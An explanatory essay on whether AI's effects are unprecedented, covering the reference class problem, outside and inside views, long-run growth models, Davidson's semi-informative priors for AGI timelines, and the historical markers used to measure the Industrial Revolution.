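# Is AI unprecedented? Comparing it with earlier great changes

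## What does it mean to call a change unprecedented?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing techniques that let machines do things that normally require human intelligence, such as holding a conversation, writing software or recognising a face. People tend to judge its importance by comparing it with an earlier change, such as the start of farming, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution or electricity. Some conclude that nothing earlier comes close. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, said in a conversation at Stanford that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across mental work) could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster" (McDowell, 2026). Others doubt that AI is unprecedented at all. An essay published by the technology publisher O'Reilly asked whether "the notion that AI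 is somehow unprecedented" is simply a misleading guide, one that has already influenced investment and government policy.

It is hard to tell how far these two positions even conflict, since neither comes with a quantity that anyone could look up.

### New under one description, old under another

Every event is new if it is described in enough detail. The railway was the first system to use steam engines to pull carriages along iron rails, but it was also a cheaper way to move coal overland, as canals and turnpike roads had been before it. Similarly, programs that draft legal letters on request are recent, but machines have been taking over work people did by hand for centuries. Evidence can settle whether a change is unprecedented only if the speaker specifies a quantity, a set of cases to compare with, and a period.

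Climate scientists define such claims well. In the *Summary for Policymakers* of the 2021 report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Allan, Arias and colleagues write that global surface temperature has risen faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the last 2,000 years. Because the claim specifies a quantity, a comparison set and a period, one earlier half-century of faster warming within that period would disprove it. They assess the temperature itself separately. The decade 2011–2020 was probably warmer than the warm period of about 6,500 years ago, but its temperature overlaps with estimates for about 125,000 years ago, so it is not a clear record over that longer span.

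Calling a change unprecedented can mean at least four different things. The change may be new in kind, meaning that it has some property no earlier case had. It may be new in level, meaning that a quantity has reached a value it never reached before. For example, Allan and colleagues report that carbon dioxide is at its highest concentration in at least two million years. It may be new in rate, meaning that a quantity is changing faster than it ever did. It may also be new in breadth, meaning that an unusual number of things are changing at once. A single retreating glacier is not unusual, but almost all the world's glaciers have been retreating together since the 1950s, which had not happened in at least 2,000 years.

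Newness in kind is the easiest of these to establish, and patent offices regularly certify something like it. It is interesting only when there is an argument that the new property changes the outcome. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay from a blog on AI's likely effects, makes one such argument, that AI may become the first technology more adaptable than people. When earlier machines made a job obsolete, workers moved to one that machines could not yet do. If AI could learn the next job faster than a person can retrain, workers would lose that option.

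### Choosing what to compare with

Most of the vocabulary for choosing comparisons comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* explains it with a story about a school textbook. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years, and the Ministry of Education never used it.

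The two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the causes and details of the case itself, here the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's recollections supplied an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar past cases. The teams he recalled formed the reference class, the set of past cases that one judges a new case to belong to. The 40 percent was a base rate, how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. If someone had counted each team's finished chapters every month, the count would have been a marker, a measurable quantity whose path over time shows whether a change was exceptional. A team that finished in two years would have been unprecedented in rate, at least among the teams Fox knew.

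Kahneman admits that the near-perfect forecast was a fluke. His general case for the outside view depends on choosing the right reference class, which was easy for textbooks. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) warned a group of technologists that determining the class often brings "many difficulties". Much of the disagreement about AI is over which class it belongs to.

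### Growth rates and doubling times

Levels and rates are easy to confuse, because anything that grows steadily breaks records all the time. Suppose a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year. Its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, is

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year this gives 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 0.1% a year it gives about 700. After a century, an economy growing at 3% is 19 times its original size. One growing at 0.1% is about a tenth larger, which hardly anyone living in it would notice.

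Something that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially, so every year brings both its highest level and its largest absolute increase so far. Neither record means that anything unusual has happened, but a change in the doubling time might.

The time the world economy takes to double has shortened a great deal. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, compiled estimates of gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, it rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. The starting figure is little more than an educated guess (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each). Taken at face value, though, the series implies nearly nine doublings in the almost 12,000 years before 1820, an average of one about every 1,300 years. The next two centuries brought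 between six and seven, or one about every 30 years. Economists call this pattern superexponential growth, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so doubling times shorten.

### When is a record rate surprising?

The word "unprecedented" is hard to apply to superexponential growth. If doubling times have been shrinking for thousands of years, a record growth rate is to be expected, just as a record level is under steady growth. On an ordinary graph, the Industrial Revolution looks like a sudden, near-vertical rise. But when Roodman redrew his series on axes that turn this kind of acceleration into a straight line, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrank to "gentle ripples on a long-term climb". In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), the research group AI Impacts plotted output against doubling time and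 also found the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend, in what it calls a very crude analysis.

A better test is whether people at the time could have expected the change. One fits a model only to a marker's values up to some date, then uses it to estimate a range of likely values for the next date. The change counts as unprecedented in rate if the model gave a very low probability to a value as high as the actual one.

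Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built such a model. Informally, it is

growth rate = *s* · *y*^*B* + δ + random shock

where *y* is gross world product, *s* and *B* are numbers to estimate from the data, and δ stands for gains or losses that do not depend on the size of the economy. If *B* were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate from the full series is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the size-dependent part of the growth rate by nearly half. Acceleration is therefore built into the baseline, and only more acceleration than usual will stand out.

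Roodman fitted the model to data through 1700 and simulated many histories up to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, higher than in about 19 of every 20 simulated histories. That alone is weak evidence, because he ran the test for 14 dates, and the odds are about even that at least one would land that high by luck. But 1870 and 1913 also came out above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model's data included the earlier surge. If the model were right and the 14 results independent, three in a row above the 90th percentile would turn up in only about one in 90 such sets of tests. Roodman takes this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. That seems fair, but the probability depends on the model, and 1820 would have looked far stranger against a baseline of constant growth.

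The same test can also detect unexpectedly slow growth. Since 1960, the world economy has grown more slowly than the model would have predicted from its earlier history.

### AI so far and AI in prospect

People often confuse the claim that AI has already changed the world at an unprecedented rate with the claim that it would do so if it came to replace most human labour. We can check the first against existing data, such as output, employment or the number of people using AI. No present measurement directly settles the second, so it has to rest on an outside view drawn from earlier upheavals, an inside view of what such machines could do, or both.

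Hassabis was talking about the future effects of AI. *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, an article in The Decoder, reports another interview in which he described the change as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". Ten times the impact in a tenth of the time would be a hundred times as much change per year. He does not specify what he is measuring, so it is probably better to read the figure as an expression of scale than as a forecast.

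Someone can consistently believe that AI will bring unprecedented change without believing that it already has. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* is by a writer who calls predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic, but who sees a strong case that AI will be a bigger change than farming or the Industrial Revolution within 50 years. Modest effects today would not refute that view, and forecasts of great change are not evidence that any has happened yet.

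The prospective claim is about a system that does not exist. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, conceded at the start that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented". He still collected reference classes for the risk that it would cause a catastrophe, reasoning that some classes, or at least analogies, were available. People who agree about every fact of AI's progress can still disagree about whether a loose reference class is better than none.

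### A scale for how much changes

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to specify how large a change would have to be to justify comparison with major historical transitions. The paper responds to loose use of the term "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, who works on philanthropic funding, had defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The White House must have meant something different in 2018 when it announced that AI was already "quickly transforming American life".

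Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale starts from what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Giving up electricity now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people, and nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers weigh the risks of war. Both changes are practically irreversible, but electricity reached nearly every part of life and nuclear weapons only a few. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add breadth as a second criterion and then extremity, meaning the size of the change, as a third, which gives the scale three levels.

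| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change as broad as that, and large enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

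They thought that wider use of the AI of their day, in surveillance or autonomous weapons, might be enough for the narrow level. They saw better language models as one plausible path to the middle level. For the radical level, they had in mind systems that could perform most economically relevant tasks, whether as one machine or as many separate services, so this level mostly applies to possible future AI.

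The scale is useful mainly because it separates electricity from the Industrial Revolution, which casual comparisons treat as interchangeable. But its levels describe potential, so placing a technology on the scale is a forecast. Speed hardly affects the placement, so a technology that matched electricity's effects in ten years would sit on the same level as electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do suggest that AI might reach that level much faster, but they leave the timing for later research. The top level also has no single invention as its precedent, since changes that large seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with the rest of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI is arguably a cluster already, because it is a method that yields many different technologies. That may be right, but it also makes it harder to decide what to compare AI with.

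### Three rival answers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions, and should expect its effects to be profound but gradual. A second view builds on the economist Robin Hanson's division of history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate. On this view, AI will probably cause the next jump to a faster rate. *AI is not normal technology* defends a third view against Narayanan and Kapoor, that gradual early effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies, and that it may not fit any past class.

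## How should a reference class be chosen for a new technology?

Deciding which class a case belongs to is difficult, and philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. It is much older than AI and arises even in ordinary questions, such as whether a sick man should travel.

### One case, many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives. Both statistics can be true, and both apply to Smith, but they support opposite decisions about whether he should go. Most people would probably rely on the statistic for consumptives, because his disease seems more relevant to his health than his birthplace. But that judgment comes from medical knowledge, not from the two statistics. Both could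 be true whether nearly all English consumptives die in Madeira or nearly all recover.

The problem is milder when one class contains the other, as the class of Englishmen contains Englishmen aged fifty. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who coined the phrase "reference class problem", advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Members of a narrower class resemble the case at hand more closely, but there are fewer of them, so their average typically has a larger error (about twice as large with a quarter as many cases). Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, endorses the advice but adds that one should narrow a class only by attributes that matter to the outcome. Sorting patients by street number, for example, would shrink the samples without improving the forecasts.

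Reichenbach's rule does not help Smith, because neither of his classes contains the other. The same is true of AI's two classes, general-purpose technologies and jumps in world growth, and at most one or two cases, such as steam power, belong to both. Franklin regards this version of the problem as unsolved. If two classes give conflicting estimates and nobody has data on their overlap, people can only argue about which feature matters more.

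The reference class problem looks worst for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class and so must pick the class before they can state one. But the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that rival accounts of what probability means have versions of the same problem. Someone who treats probability as a reasonable degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which statistics should constrain the belief. Some versions of these accounts avoid the problem, but Hájek thought they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

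Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Smith then has one chance of recovering given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and the two no longer conflict. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which probability Smith should act on.

### Can statistics pick the class?

Lawyers also have to choose reference classes. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. This depends on her risk before the spill. Her side may compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes that earlier risk look low. The defence will stress that she smokes, which makes it look higher. A class defined by every known fact about her would contain only her, so it would provide no statistics. A jury can reject a silly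 class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but Cheng expects both sides to offer plausible classes, and a jury's intuition is little help in choosing between those.

Cheng's solution is to treat the choice of a class as a choice of statistical model. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from their hours of study. A wiggly curve can pass closer to the existing data than a straight line does, but some of its wiggles follow random noise, so it predicts the next group of students worse. An overly narrow class has the same fault, and an overly broad one is like a line too simple to follow a real pattern. Statisticians have scores for balancing the two. A common one is the Akaike information criterion,

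AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is how many quantities the model has to estimate and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. Lower scores are better, so an extra quantity is worth including only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

Cheng admits that such a score can only rank the classes someone has proposed, not find the best possible one. That is enough for a court with two parties in front of it. The argument about AI also has only a few rival classes to compare, but scoring them requires enough cases. A standard correction for small samples adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1) to the AIC, where *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate. A straight line has three (its slope, its height and the scatter around it), so with four cases, which is about how many jumps in growth Hanson counts, the denominator is zero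 and the model gets no score.

Franklin prefers a simpler method. He counts a feature as relevant if it correlates with the outcome, and his ideal reference class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. One then checks whether the class has enough members. His example is Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler caught at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York. A court had to estimate how much heroin Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips, and it used the average found on other Nigerian smugglers at the airport in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody thought other toll collectors were the right comparison. When people cannot tell from the data which features are relevant, they have to rely on prior knowledge, and Franklin wants others to scrutinise it, for instance by cross-examination.

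Choosing a reference class is easier when there are many forecasts to make. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from predicting for many individuals at once. Suppose two models of hospital patients fit the overall statistics equally well but disagree about some patients. If there are enough of those patients, they form a class of their own, and their outcomes will be evidence against at least one of the models. Statistics alone cannot test the models this way on a single individual. AI's total effect on the world is like that single individual, because the world develops AI only once. For narrower questions, such as how quickly firms take up a new tool, there are many cases to learn from.

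### Where outside views have worked

The evidence for outside views comes mostly from people predicting when they will finish something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes two studies in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who had described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so planning the details had made the forecast worse. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had usually finished similar work, the students answered "one day before", which would have been an almost perfect forecast.

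Governments have adopted the method for much larger projects. The Wikipedia article *Reference class forecasting* credits the theory to Kahneman and Tversky and the practical version to the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote guidance that the UK Department for Transport published in 2004. Planners look up how far finished projects of the same type ran over budget and raise their own estimate accordingly. The first such forecast was part of a review of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh.

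These studies tested outside views under favourable conditions. There were many past cases, the new case resembled them about as closely as they resembled each other, and the result arrived soon enough for people to learn from it. People also tend to be too optimistic about their own plans, so their errors usually run in a known direction. Yudkowsky compares predicting a student's homework to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar balls. None of the studies asked people to forecast the effects of a new kind of technology decades ahead, so they give little direct support to outside views of AI. They also don't show that inside views would do better there.

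Roko, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that the method works because things that share visible features usually also share the hidden features that determine what happens to them. Students with a history of late essays, for example, presumably still have the same habits, even if nobody can say exactly what those habits are. The method should fail when things look alike but differ in the hidden features that matter, which may be true of a new technology and the earlier ones it resembles.

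### Reference class tennis

By 2005, Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI had a useful reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought an outside view works only if the past cases are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die. Hanson replied that useful comparisons need much less than that. He suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, then checking how many of the events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had chosen this class with a good idea of what it would contain. No ready-made list of such predictions existed, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited them.

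In the LessWrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a blogger called taw later proposed a class quite close to Hanson's. Many readers of the site expected a singularity, roughly an explosive rise in machine intelligence that transforms the world. taw grouped this with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of zero. He likewise grouped cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, with everything else that has promised eternal life.

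Other commenters easily changed the class. RolfAndreassen put cryonics among technologies that let people recover from what had once counted as irreversible death. That class includes heart transplants and resuscitation, so it makes cryonics look much better. He then criticised his own suggestion because all his examples concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve whatever information is in a brain. Another reader answered that people have survived long periods without air after drowning in icy water. The commenters were now arguing about how brains work and using the classes to organise evidence about mechanisms.

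Yudkowsky summarised taw's rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time". It would have ruled out the Wright brothers' aeroplane, whose predecessors had all failed. It also correctly rules out perpetual motion machines, which have a similar record of failure, so that record alone could not have separated the two cases. As the commenters pointed out, people had other reasons for telling them apart, even in advance. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, while well-understood physics forbids perpetual motion.

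Another problem with taw's class is that its members are beliefs that a new world is coming. Farming and industry remade the world whether or not anyone had prophesied them. The poor record of prophets is a good reason to distrust people who announce a new world, and AI forecasters should probably take it more seriously than they like to. But we can't use it to estimate how often the world changes that much.

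Hanson's own class, by contrast, consists of events. He grouped a future jump in growth from AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. From these he extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two after the next jump. He also predicted that people would find excuses for treating that jump as an exception, much as investors had during the dotcom boom.

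Yudkowsky called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another class. To illustrate, he suggested grouping AI that repeatedly improves its own design with the origin of life and the arrival of human design after billions of years of evolution. Anyone who had expected things to continue much as before would have been absurdly wrong both times. A class is useful for forecasting only if we can identify it before the outcome. Afterwards, someone will be able to say that the right class was obvious, whatever happens: the origin of life if AI takes off suddenly, farming if the whole economy speeds up, or a failed prophecy if nothing much happens.

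Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept vague conclusions, a method he calls the weak inside view. He thinks people too often use the phrase "outside view" to end an argument that should continue. Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, because he had engaged with Yudkowsky's causal arguments at length. He thought that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Both describe the world through abstractions, such as "growth rate" or "self-improvement", and their value depends on how well grounded those abstractions are. Outside views mostly use surface features that people already know to be informative, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference, which leave more room for error. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to say what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how other people had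 fared when they relied on those ideas.

As another test, Yudkowsky proposed removing the labels and listing the underlying events. We would then ask how much we can learn about a machine that redesigns itself from the doubling time of ancient farming populations. He thought we could learn very little.

Hanson seems right that both sides need abstractions, and that a theory of self-improving machines had not been tested on many cases. But the same standard counts against his own reference class. Economists have long used growth rates successfully, whereas the idea of a growth *mode* rests on a few transitions, some dated only roughly. Yudkowsky's method has similarly thin support. He names a few thinkers who beat the outside view, such as the physicist Leo Szilard on nuclear weapons, and he may have chosen them in hindsight too.

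Some of the disagreement was about which outcome to predict. Larks, another commenter under taw's post, defended outside views by pointing to economic growth, which had continued at about 2 or 3% a year even though people had repeatedly expected a shortage of coal or food to stop it. Yudkowsky answered by citing nuclear weapons, aeroplanes, computers and the internet, which nobody could have foreseen by assuming that new things never happen. Larks replied that aeroplanes had not raised the trend rate of growth. Both were right, because Larks was talking about the growth rate and Yudkowsky about whether new technologies would appear.

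### Using several classes at once

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, suggests that forecasters stop looking for the one right class. He thinks an outside view works best when the past cases share a causal structure with the new one, and an inside view when people understand the causes well and know of few similar cases. His example is a version of Moore's law in which the speed of a single processor grows exponentially. That speed had kept rising through several changes of hardware, so an outside view suggested that it would continue to rise. An inside view, based on calculations about energy use and heat, suggested that the growth would stop in about 2005, and it stopped in 2004.

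This is only a partial success for the inside view. After a reader asked whether anyone had made the prediction beforehand, a researcher working with Muehlhauser checked the semiconductor industry's technical roadmaps. They had identified the main obstacle, current leaking through ever smaller transistors, and had warned of trouble between 2003 and 2005. But the 2001 to 2005 editions still projected speeds that turned out to be much too high, though the industry described them as targets. So experts had good causal knowledge in advance but had trouble turning it into numbers, even for a machine they had designed themselves.

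For cases that fit neither method well, Muehlhauser recommends combining several outside views and then adjusting the result for anything specific that one knows. In his example, a visitor is choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and the visitor's usual taste for Asian cooking each give a forecast of how much the visitor will enjoy the food, and the visitor weights these forecasts by how well each source tends to predict. The visitor would have reason to override the result after eating a berry that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. Muehlhauser would also like people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

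Combining classes also addresses Yudkowsky's complaint, quoted by Muehlhauser, that a single class can give a far more precise answer than anyone's knowledge justifies, such as a doubling time of between a month and a year for the next growth mode. Classes that disagree will at least produce a wider range.

It is hard to decide how much weight each class should get. The visitor can set the weights from past meals, but nobody has a series of earlier AI transitions from which to learn whether electricity or farming is the better guide. A commenter under *Outside view as the main debiasing technique* observed that one needs an inside view to put anything into a class, and one also needs it to weight the classes. Combining bad classes doesn't make a good one, either. In a comment under *Multitudinous outside views*, the post's author complained of people who use a class that works badly because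 they can't find a better one. If every class consists of technologies that needed people to operate and improve them, for example, their average will tell us little about a technology that might not.

### A worked example

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, shows how much the choice of class can matter. Davidson estimated the probability that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036, given only that people had been trying since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He called the results "semi-informative priors", meaning starting probabilities that use a little background knowledge and that forecasters should then revise using other evidence.

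The method begins with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced with a question about the sunrise. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first one we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (*n* + 2)

It is as if we had seen two extra trials, one success and one failure, before we started. If each year of AI research is a trial, the 64 failures from 1956 to 2020 make the chance for the next year 1/66. To find the chance of at least one success in 16 years, we first multiply the chances of failing each time:

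65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

Almost everything cancels, and the chance of AGI by 2036 comes out at about 20%.

Davidson thinks this is far too high because the rule, applied in 1956 with *n* = 0, gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects would have found those odds implausible. The result also depends on arbitrary choices, such as the length of a trial. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

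He therefore replaces the 50% with a chance of success in the first year, 1/*N*, that seems reasonable for projects of this kind. In the simplest version of his model, the chance after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the same cancelling gives

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 / (*N* + 79)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Davidson uses four reference classes to choose *N*.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036, given failure to 2020 |
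|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; cautious 4%; optimistic 12% |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

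Davidson considers ambitious technologies the most relevant class. The 11 scientific and technological successes he lists took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. To allow for this, his cautious estimate assumes a 25% chance of success in the first century of work, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. The method can be checked against the technologies people were trying to build in 2020, because giving every one of them a high chance would predict an implausible number of transformative inventions within ten years. Davidson's limit based on developments that transformed work assumes that history contains two of them, though he admits that the number with an impact like AGI's might be zero.

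The data are best for mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson nevertheless calls this the least informative of his classes, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. This makes Reichenbach's advice awkward to follow, since the class with the most reliable statistics also seems the least relevant.

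Davidson's preferred first-year chances run from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and he warns that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. One could also count failures from 5000 BCE, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. With a first-year chance of 1/100, this lowers the result from 8.9% to about 0.2%. That seems to give modern years too little weight, since much more happens in them. Weighting each year by the technological progress made in it raises the result to 5%. Measuring trials by increases in computing power raises Davidson's central answer from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. After weighing several versions together, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

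These numbers are useful as an example of how to get from a reference class to a probability, not as a forecast for today. By design, they leave out how capable AI systems are and how fast those systems are improving, which many people would consider the most important evidence. They also include nothing after 2020.

In a comment on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report on LessWrong, one reader argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, and that the method is useless. The objection has some force, since 1956 was hardly a single attempt that might have succeeded. But the model does not depend on taking the trials literally. Within the model, a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success in the first 299 years, and someone can judge whether that is reasonable without believing in a first trial.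 They still have to decide which past projects to learn from.

### Tests for a proposed class

A forecaster should decide what outcome to predict before choosing the class. Larks and Yudkowsky talked past each other because one was asking about trend growth and the other about whether new things get invented. With AI, electricity might be a good guide to how fast firms reorganise but a poor guide to wages if machines can do every job. Deciding in advance how to collect cases would also help with Yudkowsky's worry about selective memory. To test Hanson's class of supposedly incomparable predictions, for example, someone could take every technology forecast in one magazine over fifty years, pick out those that claimed to have no precedent, and score them all.

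The cases should also share a mechanism with the new one, and whoever proposes the class should be able to describe that mechanism. For general-purpose technologies, it might be that firms need years to redesign their work around a new tool. If so, the class is informative about AI for as long as people have to do the redesigning. Describing a mechanism takes an inside view, so this test won't end the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. But it turns a dispute about labels into one people can investigate, as happened when RolfAndreassen noticed that all his examples were pumps.

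The number of cases also matters, because a small class rules out little. If something has happened in none of four independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. With none in a hundred cases, that limit falls to about 3%. A forecaster who says "this has never happened" should therefore give the number of cases, since the claim can be strong evidence or almost none.

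Finally, a forecaster should report how much the answer changes with the reference class. If several defensible classes give similar answers, the choice between them hardly matters. In Davidson's example, the limits and estimates from the last three classes in the table lie between 6% and 9%, while the figures within the class of ambitious technologies run from 0.5% to 12%. Better data on how often scientific fields reach their goals, including the fields that failed, would therefore probably narrow his estimate more than further argument about which class AGI belongs to.

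## Which measurements marked the Industrial Revolution as exceptional?

People who expect AI to have enormous effects usually compare it with the Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand tools and muscle power to machines and coal. Historians generally date it to Britain between about 1760 and 1830. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tried to measure how large a change it was. Research for Open Philanthropy had led him to look for future developments that might matter as much, and he wanted to know how large they would have to be.

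Muehlhauser charted six markers of human well-being from about 1000 BCE to 2000: life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person uses, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. All six stay nearly flat for most of those three thousand years and then change sharply after 1800. To choose them, he listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him and looked for estimates of each that went back that far. He found nothing usable for happiness, or for social ties such as trust and friendship. The capacity to make war stands in for technology in general, on the reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods there.

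### Where the six markers come from

For three of the markers, the flat part of the line is mostly historians' judgment. No world series of life expectancy covers ancient or medieval times, so Muehlhauser collected regional estimates, such as 22 years for Benedictine monks in fifteenth-century Canterbury and 22 to 35 for people in ancient China, and drew a slowly rising line between 25 and 30 to represent the world average. Estimates of extreme poverty, meaning living on less than a dollar a day after adjusting for the cost of living, begin in 1820. For earlier years he drew another gentle slope, because nearly everyone was extremely poor. The democracy ratings he used, from a dataset called Polity IV, begin in 1800, when 0.69% of people lived in a democracy. His chart shows zero for every earlier year, which he admits is somewhat inaccurate, but he is confident that earlier ratings would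 not change the overall shape.

He is probably right about the shape. But a smooth consensus line doesn't show how much the real quantity fluctuated, and we need to know that to judge how unusual the later change was.

Output per person has a fuller series of estimates. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1998) used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for the years from 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew faster as the world got richer, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held before 1820 and used population growth to estimate output per person in those earlier years.

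DeLong called these early figures "largely-Malthusian estimates" in his introduction to a 2014 reprint by the think tank Equitable Growth. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it has used up any gain in the food supply. The flat line for output per person therefore rests mainly on evidence that population grew slowly and a theory of why. It is also hard to check. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, only DeLong's and Maddison's long-run series of world growth come close to best practice.

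DeLong also multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he called somewhat arbitrary, to account for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of the world's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary statistics leave out the benefit of being able to buy them. The figures Muehlhauser used, $90 to $200 a year before 1800 and $6,539 in 2000, include this adjustment.

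### How Ian Morris measured energy and war

The historian Ian Morris built the remaining two markers to help explain why the West came to dominate the world. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) scores societies on energy capture, the size of their largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. On each trait, the highest-scoring society in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society gets points in proportion. Muehlhauser took the energy and war series from a later version of this work.

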